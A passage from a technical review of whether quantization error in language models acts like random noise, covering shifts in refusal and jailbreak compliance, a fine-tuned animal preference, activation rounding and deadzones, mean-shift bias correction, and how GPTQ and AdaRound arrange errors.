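Refusal responds to the error differently from the average loss. Reversing the real error changed the sign of the shift in refusal in both models, though neither reversed shift is statistically significant on its own. The linear term, which is half the difference between the shifts from the real and reversed errors, is 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and both are clearly different from zero.

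Kaya found the same pattern by halving the error. The added loss fell to 23% of its original value in Qwen2.5-3B and 13% in Llama-3.2-3B, roughly as the square law predicts. But 44% and 56% of the shifts in behaviour remained, as expected if the effect is mostly linear. In Llama-3.2-3B, the half-size error raised the loss by only 0.005, which a perplexity test would probably miss, yet the share of jailbreak prompts the model fulfilled fell by 5.8 percentage points.

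The random draws shifted the refusal rate in both directions, averaging +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya therefore classifies the shift from quantization in each model as specific to the rounding error, meaning that an arbitrary change of the same size would not push the model the same way on average.

But this does not show that rounding errors in general affect refusal differently from random errors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six random shifts have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real shift is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real shift is 2.8 standard deviations from the average. If the real error were a seventh draw from the same distribution, it would still have a one-in-seven chance of producing the largest shift in a chosen direction. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 random draws instead of six.

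The results are compatible with treating quantization error as random noise, with each quantized model as one draw. Under that assumption, refusal rates could change by several points, but the changes would average out to about zero over many draws. The assumption can't be used to predict whether a given 4-bit model will refuse more or less, which someone deploying that model needs to know.

Llama-3.2-3B may not fit even this version of the noise model. Its compliance changed by an average of −4.8 points with the three shuffled errors and +2.5 points with the three Gaussian ones. The shuffles may have preserved something that matters, such as the sum of the errors in each group, or the difference may be chance. The quadratic part of the shift from real quantization error is −3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −6.6 to 0, so damage of any kind may also have a weak tendency to make this model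 less compliant.

To check how precisely these shifts can be measured, Kaya also added the real error to 16-bit weights instead of running the 4-bit model. The two versions should be equivalent, and their losses differed by less than 0.001, but the shift in Qwen2.5-3B was +4.8 points rather than +6.2. Differences of about a point between two controls therefore mean little.

### A learned preference

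*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* tested a behaviour that fine-tuning had added to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers asked one copy of the model, the teacher, to prefer pandas and to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained other copies, the students, on the numbers alone, and the students came to prefer pandas too. This effect is called subliminal learning. When asked for their favourite animal, the students gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control models trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

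The researchers quantized the students to 4 bits with HQQ (Half-Quadratic Quantization), a method that needs no sample data, and then reversed or shuffled its errors within groups of 64 weights. For comparison, they trained other students on text that stated the preference openly, stopping when the probability of "panda" reached about 51%. The table gives that probability for two training runs of each kind.

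| Error added to the weights | Controls, average | Students trained on numbers | Students trained on open text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| Real HQQ error | 17.5% | 65.2%, 71.6% | 56.5%, 57.9% |
| Reversed | 11.8% | 44.0%, 46.5% | 35.9%, 36.8% |
| Shuffle 1 | 10.8% | 44.0%, 53.5% | 42.8%, 41.4% |
| Shuffle 2 | 16.7% | 25.9%, 25.1% | 43.6%, 38.2% |
| Shuffle 3 | 15.8% | 70.2%, 76.8% | 50.1%, 47.2% |
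| Shuffle 4 | 10.2% | 28.6%, 43.5% | 43.0%, 38.2% |

In the two students trained on numbers, the real error raised the probability by 12 and 16 points, and the reversed error lowered it by 9 points in both, so a large part of the effect is linear, as with refusal. The shuffles changed the probability by between −31 and +21 points, although every group kept the same set of errors. Three draws of Gaussian noise, matched to the size of the HQQ error in each layer, lowered it by 1–2, 6–9 and 20–22 points.

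The researchers conclude that the arrangement of the errors, rather than their size, determines whether the preference grows or shrinks. When they compared two real quantizers with the output layer left at 16 bits, HQQ raised the probability to 61% and 67%, while NF4 lowered it to 28% and 30%, even though their errors differed in size by only about 4%.

Both results fall within the range of the four shuffles. Two random arrangements could differ just as much, so the results don't show that either quantizer has a special effect on this preference. Six of the seven random draws weakened the preference. Damage may usually do so, but seven draws are too few to establish it.

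Each student's HQQ error has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original model's, so the two students must have received similar errors. The two training runs therefore do not double the number of errors tested, and it is not surprising that the students usually responded alike.

More than 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the students' weights, measured along its original direction, survived both HQQ and NF4 quantization. The rounding error therefore seems to have had an effect of its own, rather than simply erasing what the students had learned.

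The students trained on open text were less sensitive to the same kinds of error, with probabilities between 36% and 58%. The effect of noise on a behaviour may therefore depend on how the model acquired it, as well as on the error. But these students had trained for only 9 steps instead of 342, and their weights had changed by a different amount. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the size of the change.

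### Can a noisy copy reveal mistakes?

Quantization error could also be useful if it changes a model's answers mostly when the model is uncertain. *One Model, Two Precisions* tests this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. For each question, an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B picks an answer, and a second copy with fewer bits assigns that answer a probability. If the probability is low, the answer may be wrong.

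The researchers scored this warning by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless warning scores 0.5. They compared a 4-bit RTN copy with copies whose weights had Gaussian noise of the same size as the RTN error, matched either per tensor or per group of 128 weights.

| Second copy | Draws | Average accuracy | Average AUROC | Range of AUROC |
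|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit RTN | 1 | 36.8% | 0.550 | – |
| Noise matched per tensor | 3 | 38.4% | 0.597 | 0.531 to 0.649 |
| Noise matched per group | 2 | 30.6% | 0.511 | 0.468 to 0.553 |

The researchers find no evidence that the warning depends on quantization, because the noise draws differ from one another as much as they differ from rounding. That conclusion is fair, but the test was unlikely to find a difference because none of the copies gives a useful warning at this error size. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer, which measures how evenly the copy spreads probability over the options, has an AUROC of 0.686 and requires no second copy. Only a 6-bit copy did as well, with an AUROC of 0.688, and the researchers did not test random noise of the same size as that copy's error.

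Across all 14 rounded and noisy copies, those that changed more answers gave worse warnings, and both kinds of copy followed the same trend. For this use, the amount of damage seems to matter more than its source. A predictor that already used the model's confidence gained 0.015 in AUROC from one noisy copy, compared with 0.010 from the best rounded copy.

The level at which noise is matched may matter as much as the choice between noise and rounding. Noise matched per group should resemble the real error more closely, since it follows the actual step sizes. Yet it averaged 6.2 points lower in accuracy than rounding, while noise matched per tensor averaged only 1.6 points higher. With two and three draws, these differences could easily be chance.

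### Noise on top of quantization

If quantization error acts like independent noise, its variance should add to the variance of any further noise added to the quantized model. For example, rounding error with a standard deviation of 0.002 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 would give a total standard deviation of about 0.0036. The quantized model should then do slightly worse than the original at every level of added noise, and the gap should shrink as the added noise grows.

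Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, found the opposite. They tested 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters on writing short Python programs, before and after quantization to 8 bits or 4-bit NF4. They added Gaussian or uniform noise at five levels from 0.0001 to 0.01 and counted how many programs passed all their tests. Without noise, 8-bit quantization lowered the pass rate by 0.36% on average and 4-bit by 1.19%. With noise of 0.003 or more, most of the quantized models did better than the originals, sometimes by a wide margin. CodeGen-2B was an exception, and at the highest noise level both versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell almost to zero.

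The gaps between quantization levels protect a model from small changes only if the model rounds its weights again after noise is added. Rounding would then remove any change of less than half a step. Fang and colleagues suggest that the gaps provide this protection, but the gaps have no such effect if the noise remains in the weights.

The procedure may explain the result better, because the noise went only to "gradient-related parameters". The experiment used PyTorch, which allows gradients only for floating-point numbers, and a quantization library that stores the quantized matrices as integers. The noise may therefore have missed most of the weights in the quantized models and reached only the parts that stayed in floating point, while the original models received it everywhere. The quantized models would then have seemed more tolerant only because they received less noise.

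The experiment also used the same noise levels for every model and matrix instead of matching them to the quantization error, and the two types of noise differed in strength at the same nominal level. Uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.0058, so it has only a third of the energy of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both that quantization makes models more robust and that rounding error combines with other noise differently from what the noise model predicts.

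### Larger models and other quantizers

The four November studies used models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters, and average measures may not always follow the noise model in larger ones. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) compares the KL divergence of five quantized models with predictions that assume independent errors. At 32 billion parameters, the divergence far exceeded the prediction. Almost all of the excess came from a single weight matrix, in which the rounding errors of two input channels lined up instead of cancelling.

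The researchers quantized only that matrix to 4 bits and measured a KL divergence of 196 nats per sequence, about the same as the 193 for the fully quantized model. When they quantized all the other matrices instead, the divergence was only 27 nats. They also scaled the errors down to a quarter of their size, closer to the range where a second-order formula applies. At that size, the errors in the one matrix did 33 times as much damage as independent errors should have done, while those in the other matrices did 0.93 times as much.

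They then quantized the same matrix with stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. In two draws, the damage was 0.87 and 0.91 times the prediction for independent errors of that size. The noise model had therefore failed because the errors were aligned. Some of the researchers' other prespecified checks failed, and testing one model cannot establish how common such a matrix is. But even if RTN appears to do less damage than noise in a small model, it may not in a larger one.

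None of the four November studies matched noise to the errors of GPTQ or AWQ. These methods use sample data to reduce damage, so noise of the same size should overstate their average damage by more than it does RTN's. One of Kaya's comparisons fits this. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ's error was typically 11.1% of the size of the weights and RTN's was 9.3%, so GPTQ had about 40% more squared error. Yet GPTQ raised the loss only slightly more, by 0.043 compared with 0.038 for RTN.

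A smaller increase in loss does not make a quantizer's effect on refusal more predictable. AWQ raised Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 1.0 points and GPTQ lowered it by 5.2, although their losses were similar. In Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ raised the share of harmful replies by 4.8 points. MXFP4 raised that model's loss more than three times as much as AWQ did, but lowered the share of harmful replies by only 0.7 points.

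## Does activation quantization behave like noise?

The matched-noise experiments on weights left the activations at high precision. Activations are harder to quantize because a few are often far larger than the rest and many quantizers use one scale for a whole token. That scale can cover thousands of values, whereas a weight scale often covers only 64 or 128. One outlier therefore widens the quantization step for every other value in the token's vector.

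### A token with one outlier

Suppose a token has eight activations, where the first is an outlier of 14 and the other seven are between −1 and 1. The 4-bit step is 14/7 = 2, so the outlier lies on a level and has no error. The other seven are within half a step of zero, a range called the deadzone, so they round to zero. Each of their errors is the activation with its sign reversed.

A Hadamard rotation spreads the outlier over all eight values. The rotated values lie between 4.10 and 5.80, so the step falls to 0.83. The table compares rounding the values directly with rotating them, rounding, and rotating back.

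| Activation | Direct rounding | Error | With rotation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 13.76 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.88 | −0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.88 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.88 | +0.18 |
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.29 | +0.11 |

The rotation reduces the sum of squared errors from 2.80 to 0.23. Direct rounding still has a seemingly acceptable SNR of 18.5 dB (198.8/2.80), close to the 19 dB of 4-bit RTN on weights. The outlier supplies nearly all the signal energy, so the SNR barely reflects the loss of the other seven values.

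Random errors of the same size would do less harm. Suppose a later layer detects the pattern in the seven small activations by multiplying each by +1 or −1 to match its sign and adding the results. The total is 4.2 before quantization, 0 after direct rounding and 4.4 with rotation. If the errors from direct rounding had random signs, the total would still average 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With 700 such activations, random signs would give an average total of 420 and a standard deviation of 17, while direct rounding would still give zero.

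### How much of the signal rounds to zero

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* measures this loss in five models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The average crest factor (largest value divided by RMS value) ranges from 7.5 to 47 across the inputs to a layer's weight matrices. It is highest for the input to the down-projection, the last matrix in a layer's feed-forward part. At 4 bits, 93–98% of the values entering that matrix round to zero, and they carry 19–31% of the energy.

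After a Hadamard rotation across the full width, the crest factor is between 3.5 and 3.9. Only 19–22% of the down-projection's input values now round to zero, and they carry 0.5% of the energy. For normally distributed values with a crest factor of 3.7, the step is 0.53σ, and the classical theory predicts that 21% of the values round to zero and that the error has 2.3% of the signal's energy. The measured error energy is 2.1–2.6%, so both predictions closely match the measurements.

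*CrossQuant* (2024) isolated the effect of rounding activations to zero by zeroing a chosen share of them and leaving the rest unrounded, with 8-bit weights. Four OPT models tolerated 19–25% zeros without losing accuracy, but three LLaMA models tolerated only 1–2%. These limits do not apply to rotated activations, where each value mixes many original channels and the values rounded to zero contain little energy.

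### Errors of the same size in the residual stream

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers* also tests whether deletion does more damage than noise. The researchers quantized the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) at a single layer, with one scale per token and no rotation, and left the rest of the model at full precision. They compared perplexity under real and artificial errors in 12 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

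They also measured how well four of these models, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, copy from their context. In this test, called induction, the model reads random tokens and, when a token recurs, has to repeat the token that followed it last time. The unquantized models succeed 95–99% of the time. The table gives the median fraction of that accuracy that remains, taken over the four models and three depths.

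| Error in the residual stream | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quantization error | 0.998 | 0.681 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian noise matched per channel | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.681 | 0.535 |
| Real error sizes with random signs | 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.695 | 0.493 |
| Real error after rotation | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.051 |

At 3 bits, real quantization almost completely destroys copying, while both kinds of noise leave about two thirds of it. The random-sign control keeps the exact size of every error, so size cannot explain the difference. Rotation changes the structure of the errors but also makes them smaller, so it is not a matched control. Rotation fails at 2 bits, where the quantization step equals the largest value and about 93% of normally distributed values with a crest factor of 3.6 would round to zero.

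At 3 bits, none of the four models kept more than 4.2% of its copying accuracy. At 4 bits, the results varied widely around the median, from 1.4% in Pythia-1.4B to 92.6% in GPT-2. The much larger Qwen2.5-32B kept 98.3% at 3 bits. At 2 bits, it kept only 8.6% with the real error, compared with 86.8% with matched noise.

Two further controls support deletion as the cause. When the researchers randomised 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the signs, copying improved steadily until it matched the result with Gaussian noise, as the example above would suggest, since randomising half the signs undoes half the deletion on average. The researchers also moved each error to a different token, which at 4 bits reproduced only 20% of the real error's effect on perplexity. Most of the damage therefore depended on the errors being combined with the activations that produced them.

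How well the noise model works depends on how many values share a scale. For all 12 models, the researchers divided the perplexity under real quantization by the perplexity under matched noise. A ratio of 1 means that the noise does the same damage. The medians are:

| Values that share a scale | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
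| One token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 37 |
| Whole tensor | 31 | 231 | 656 | 856 |

Activation quantization error acts like noise even at 3 bits if each channel has its own scale, which prevents an outlier channel from widening the quantization step for the others. The noise model fails even at 8 bits when all channels and tokens share a scale.

### The opposite result after rotation

The second half of the study is closer to how people deploy 4-bit models. The researchers rotated and quantized the inputs to all the linear layers in each model but left the weights at high precision. They then gave each model 2,000 factual questions to answer from memory.

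Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 of them correctly before quantization. It lost 227 of these answers with the real 4-bit error and 506 with Gaussian noise. Yet the two versions had nearly the same perplexity, 8.84 and 8.94, compared with 7.81 for the original. The table compares these results with the 3-bit copying result.

| Setting | Measure | Real error | Random signs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
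| One layer, 3 bits, no rotation, four models | Copying accuracy lost | 99.9% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
| All layers, 4 bits, rotated, Llama-3.2-3B | Known answers lost | 29% | 31% | 65% |
| All layers, 4 bits, rotated, Qwen3-1.7B | Known answers lost | 42% | 45% | 49% |

Without rotation, randomizing the signs of the error removes most of the damage because it turns deletion into noise. With rotation, it makes almost no difference, as expected when the deleted values carry only 0.5% of the energy. On this test, the rotated error therefore behaves like random noise, provided that the noise has the right size at each position, which Gaussian noise apparently does not.

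The researchers attribute the excess damage from Gaussian noise to variation in the real error's size across channels. But after a full rotation, all of a token's channels have the same quantization step and similar distributions, so their errors should differ little in size. Differences between tokens seem a more likely cause. Each token's step depends on its own largest value, and random signs preserve this variation, but noise matched per channel averages over it. The paper describes the noise as matched per token in one place and per channel in another, so this explanation is uncertain.

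The two settings also differ in bit width, task and number of layers, but another comparison points to rotation as the main cause. When the researchers quantized all the linear inputs to 6 bits without rotation, matched noise damaged copying only 54% as much as the real error did in Llama-3.2-3B and 47% as much in Qwen3-1.7B. At 4 bits with rotation, matched noise did 81% to 121% as much damage as the real error across five models.

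The results for retrieval, where the model must recall the value paired with a key, are less clear. In Llama-3.2-3B with rotation, matched noise did 59% of the damage that real quantization error did in one test, but 91% in a second test with the same number of pairs.

Stochastic rounding provides a further check. Its errors average to zero but have a variance of Δ²/6, twice that of RTN, so it should double the increase in loss if only the size of the error matters. In the three fully rotated models tested, it multiplied the increase by 2.3 to 2.5. Removing the systematic part of the error therefore did not make up for the added variance.

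### What perplexity misses

The Gaussian noise result on Llama-3.2-3B is an extreme case of the paper's main finding. Within each model, perplexity correctly ranked 33 of 34 pairs of quantization settings by how many factual answers they lost, but it understated the loss. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23%.

Rare facts were the most vulnerable. At the best 4-bit settings, models lost 43–51% of the answers that none of the other three unquantized models got right. They lost only 6–9% of the answers that all three got right, except for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19%. Gaussian noise also removed mostly rare facts, so their vulnerability does not depend on the structure of rounding error.

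Rotation can also be incomplete. The QuaRot library had no Hadamard matrix for the 9,728-channel down-projection input in Qwen3-4B, so the researchers first rotated it in 19 blocks of 512, which let outliers spread only within their own block. The crest factor remained at 7.0, and the error had 8.0% of the signal's energy. Quantizing this one type of input raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.28, and applying only the deadzone errors raised it almost as much, to 10.14.

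Matched noise raised perplexity less than the real error did, to only 8.58, but it lowered retrieval accuracy more, by 10.0 percentage points compared with 4.3. A rotation across all 9,728 channels reduced the crest factor to 3.85 and made the noise and the real error about equally harmful to retrieval. Over three random rotations, it also cut the loss on TriviaQA, one of the two sets of factual questions, from 11.2 points to 6.0.

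### Why some layers are harder than others

Even with rotation, some layers lose more information than others. *PhaseQuant* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links this to "massive activations", extreme values on special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. These values appear in the first few layers and disappear near the output.

Each layer adds an update u to the running vector x, which carries information from earlier layers. If the update is much longer than x, it largely sets the quantization step, and the rounding error can drown out the older information. Zhao and colleagues use the uniform-noise model to estimate how well that information survives:

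SNR of x ∝ 2^(2b) / r², with r = ‖u‖/‖x‖.

A tenfold increase in r therefore causes a loss of 20 dB, or a little over three bits. Rotation lowers the largest value in the combined vector, but it does not change the lengths of x and u, so it cannot change r.

In models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, r was high and older information survived poorly at the depths where massive activations appear and disappear. Zhao and colleagues therefore used 8-bit activations in the first three layers and the last layer, and 4-bit activations in the rest. The models they tested had 4-bit RTN weights and a 4-bit cache of attention keys and values. With FlatQuant, which learns a transformation that evens out the activations, Llama-3-8B's perplexity fell from 6.98 to 6.54, compared with 6.14 for the original model.

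Using higher precision in four of the 32 layers removed about half the perplexity penalty, and the 4-bit weights and cache account for part of the rest. With QuaRot's random Hadamard rotation, the penalty was much larger, and the same change removed only 23% of it, lowering perplexity from 10.60 to 9.56.

These results show that the four layers account for much of the damage, but not that they are the most sensitive, because Zhao and colleagues did not try 8-bit activations in four other layers. Their formula also simplifies by rounding the running vector itself, whereas the models they tested quantize the inputs to linear layers.

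### Using the discarded part of an activation

A computer can calculate the activation quantization error exactly when it rounds, whether or not the error looks random. *ResCom* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct a layer's output. It takes the rounding residual d = x − Q(x), where x is the original activation and Q(x) is its quantized value. This residual is the quantization error with its sign reversed. For a layer with quantized weights W, rounding the activations removes exactly Wd from the output.

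Computing Wd in full would require another large high-precision multiplication, so Yang and colleagues approximate Wd with two thin matrices, whose product has rank 32, plus a constant shift. They fit these to sample text without changing the quantized weights, and in the main version they correct only the attention matrices.

On Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights and activations, the correction lowered perplexity from 7.708 to 7.147. The same model with 4-bit weights but unrounded activations had a perplexity of 6.499, so the correction removed 46% of the increase caused by activation rounding. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.96% to 36.16%, compared with 47.69% for the original model. Perplexity fell less for most other models, for example from 5.663 to 5.617 for Mistral-7B.

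The correction made almost no difference at 8 bits, where it lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity only from 6.503 to 6.502, because there was little left to correct. The uncorrected perplexities can also be used to check the square law for activations. The quantization step grows by a factor of 63/15, or 4.2, from 6 bits to 4, so the increase in loss should grow by a factor of 4.2², or 17.6. The measured factor is 21.

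A successful correction does not in itself contradict the noise model. Even perfectly random errors would be correctable if the computer knew each one. The controls are more informative, because Yang and colleagues fitted corrections of the same rank that received other inputs:

| Input to the correction | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No correction | 7.708 |
| Constant shift only | 7.715 |
| Rounded activations, Q(x) | 8.327 |
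| Unrounded activations, x | 7.242 |
| Rounding residual, d | 7.147 |

Two of these results fit the noise model. A constant shift does not help, as expected if the errors average to about zero. The rounded activations do not help either, which suggests that they contain little usable information about the error.

The result for unrounded activations is harder to reconcile with the idea that the error behaves like noise. If the error were uncorrelated with the activation, a linear correction that received only the activation should achieve almost nothing. By the researchers' measure, this correction explained only 2.1% of the error in the layers' outputs, compared with 29.4% for a correction that received the residual. But it delivered 83% of the residual correction's improvement in perplexity.

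Deletion, where an activation rounds to zero, may explain this. The residual is then the activation itself, so a correction that receives x can restore some of what rounding removed, while one that receives Q(x) gets only a zero. If deletion is the explanation, a small, activation-dependent part of the error causes much of the damage. However, the 2.1% is an unweighted average over layers, so the correction may have explained much more of the error in the few layers where it mattered most.

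## Is the weight error independent of the activations it multiplies?

If x is the vector of activations entering a layer and e holds the errors in the weights of one output, that output is off by e·x. The average square of this output error over many tokens is

E[(e·x)²] = eᵀΣe, with Σ = E[xxᵀ].

Σ is the second-moment matrix of the activations, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* that the formula is exact for any distribution of the errors.

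As with the Hessian, the noise model uses only the diagonal of Σ, and it predicts an average squared error of σ² tr(Σ) in each output, where σ² is the variance of the weight errors and tr(Σ) is the average squared length of x. A real quantizer produces a larger output error than this if its weight errors lie along directions in which the activations are large, and a smaller one if they avoid those directions.

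### A shift that does not average away

Activations usually have a non-zero mean. If μ is the vector of mean activations and C is their covariance matrix, then Σ = μμᵀ + C, and the squared output error splits into two parts:

eᵀΣe = (e·μ)² + eᵀCe.

The fluctuating part, eᵀCe, comes from differences between tokens and averages out. The mean shift, e·μ, is the same for every token.

The four weights from the hand-worked example have errors of 0, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04. Suppose their activations average 1, 2, −1 and 0.5. The mean shift in the output is then 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.02 = +0.06. If each activation also fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 1, the rest of the output error has a standard deviation of 0.054. Averaging over 10,000 tokens reduces that fluctuation to about 0.0005, but the shift is still 0.06.

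Random weight errors that are independent of the activations also produce a mean shift, so a mean shift is not evidence that the two are related. With independent errors, the shift makes up, on average, a fraction ‖μ‖²/tr(Σ) of the squared output error.

In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) measured both parts in a small image classifier with 20,280 weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits with RTN lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 60.4%. The table gives the squared output error as a fraction of the original output's variance, averaged over layers. It splits the fluctuating part into two columns, one for the errors of individual weights and the other for the products of different weights' errors.

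| Quantized weights | Mean shift | Own errors | Products | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 0.010 | 0.018 | −0.004 | 0.024 | 60.4% |
| RTN with bias correction | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.004 | 0.014 | 75.3% |
| Kernel balancing | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.007 | 0.013 | 77.8% |
| Both | 0.000 | 0.019 | −0.007 | 0.012 | 79.7% |

The mean shift makes up about 40% of RTN's error. Bias correction removes it without changing the quantized weights, by subtracting e·μ from the bias, the constant that the layer already adds to each output. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) used such a correction for image networks in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*. They estimated the mean activations from statistics stored in the network, whereas Urban measured them on sample images.

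Urban concludes that a small systematic error matters more than a larger random one. RTN's results at other bit widths support this. At 5 bits, its squared error should be about 0.005, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Interpolating between 4 and 5 bits suggests that an RTN-like error of 0.014 would lower accuracy by about 11 points. The bias-corrected network has that much error but lost only 6 points.

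### Errors that look independent

Kernel balancing, the other correction in the table, makes the individual weights less accurate. In this network, each kernel has nine weights, which multiply a patch of neighbouring pixels or features. Neighbouring inputs are often nearly equal, so the error in a kernel's output depends mainly on the sum of its nine weight errors. Kernel balancing rounds a few weights the other way until that sum is within half a step of zero. If the errors add up to +1.35 steps, for example, rounding a weight of 1.55 steps down to 1 instead of up to 2 reduces the sum to +0.35. Urban's implementation changed 1,495 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the same rule from the weights alone, applied it without tools, and reached 77.95%.

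Before this correction, RTN's errors within a kernel looked like independent draws. The sum of nine independent uniform errors has a standard deviation of 0.87 steps, so its absolute value should average about 0.69. The measured averages in the four layers with kernels were between 0.59 and 0.73. The network still lost 21 points of accuracy with RTN, and kernel balancing did better because its errors are not independent.

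### Mean shifts in language models

Language models also have strong mean activations. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B design and measured the ratio ‖μ‖/√tr(Σ). Its square is the share of squared output error that a mean shift should account for if the weight errors are independent. The ratio generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. In one late layer, the mean had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 with the direction in which the activations have the most energy. Weight errors along that direction change the output most, and most of that change is a constant shift.

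The gains from correcting the shift have been smaller in language models than in Urban's network. Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *D²Quant*, found that quantizing the attention weights clearly shifted the mean in the following normalisation layer, while quantizing the feed-forward weights caused a much smaller shift in the normalisation layer after those weights. They stored the average deviation as a bias in the normalisation layer after attention. For Qwen3-8B with 2-bit weights, this lowered perplexity from 14.72 to 14.63 and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 53.9% to 54.6%. When they also used their improved quantizer, the correction lowered perplexity from 14.41 to 14.10. The correction needs a good estimate of the mean. With 16 text samples instead of 128, perplexity rose to 15.75, worse than with no correction.

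*KBVQ-MoE* (2026) corrects the scale of each output as well as its mean, using a linear regression of the original output on the quantized one. The regression can also undo shrinkage.

*HyperQuant* (2026), by contrast, calls bias in weight quantization "harmless", arguing that neighbouring scale and offset parameters absorb it. But these parameters can absorb a shift only if someone adjusts them after quantization, as in bias correction. Urban's network lost 15 more points of accuracy without that adjustment.

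### Rounding up or down at random

If the arrangement of the errors matters this much, rounding each weight to the nearest level may not be the best choice. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Up or Down?* on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They quantized only its first layer to 4 bits, using 100 random draws of stochastic rounding.

| Rounding in the first layer | Accuracy on ImageNet |
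|---|---|
| Nearest level | 52.29% |
| Random, average of 100 draws | 52.06% (standard deviation 5.52) |
| Random, best draw | 63.06% |
| All up | 0.10% |
| All down | 0.10% |

Random rounding gives twice the mean square error of rounding to nearest, yet 48 of the 100 random draws did better. In this layer, the arrangement of the errors therefore outweighed a doubling of their mean square error.

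Rounding every weight up reduced accuracy to chance among 1,000 classes. Rounding up gives all the weights errors of the same sign, averaging half a step. Each kernel in ResNet-18's first layer has 49 weights, so its errors add up to about 25 steps, compared with about 2 if the weights are rounded to nearest and their errors are independent.

The same paper connects the output error to the Hessian. For two weights that feed the same output, the second derivative of the loss is the average product of their activations, multiplied by the curvature of the loss with respect to that output. If this curvature is roughly constant across inputs, the rise in loss is proportional to eᵀΣe. A quantizer can then use the layer's activations alone to choose errors that keep this rise small.

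AdaRound, the method the paper introduces, does this by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. Trying every combination is impossible, so it lets each weight take any value between its two nearest levels, minimises the layer's output error on sample data, and gradually pushes each weight onto one of the two levels. In Urban's network, it reached 80.7% accuracy, less than one percentage point below the original network.

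### How GPTQ makes errors cancel

GPTQ minimises the same output error with a faster procedure that suits much larger models. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Run sample text through the model and compute Σ for the layer's input.
2. Round one weight in each row to the nearest level.
3. Adjust the weights not yet rounded to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
4. Round the next weight, starting from its adjusted value, and repeat until no weights remain.

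If rounding weight q changes it by ε, the best adjustment to each remaining weight j is

ε · [H⁻¹]ⱼq / [H⁻¹]qq.

Here H is proportional to Σ, restricted to weight q and the weights not yet rounded. An earlier method chose the rounding order separately for each row. Frantar and colleagues found that any fixed order works about as well in large layers, so all rows can share the same inverse matrices. They also add 1% of H's average diagonal entry to its diagonal to keep the inverse numerically stable.

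Suppose an output has two weights, 0.64 and 0.24, on a grid with a step of 0.1. The two activations they multiply each have a mean square of 1, and the product of the activations averages 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. RTN rounds the weights to 0.6 and 0.2. Both errors are −0.04, and the mean squared output error, eᵀΣe, is 0.00608.

GPTQ also rounds 0.64 to 0.6. To compensate, it raises the other weight by 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, to 0.276, which then rounds to 0.3. The errors are now −0.04 and +0.06. Their squares add up to 0.0052, compared with 0.0032 for RTN, but eᵀΣe is only 0.00088, about a seventh of RTN's. This explains why GPTQ had the larger weight error but similar damage in Kaya's comparison of the two methods.

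GPTQ's errors are therefore related to the activations by design, and its benefit depends on new inputs resembling the sample text. If the two activations instead had an average product of −0.9, an extreme case, the output error would be 0.00952 for GPTQ and 0.00032 for RTN.

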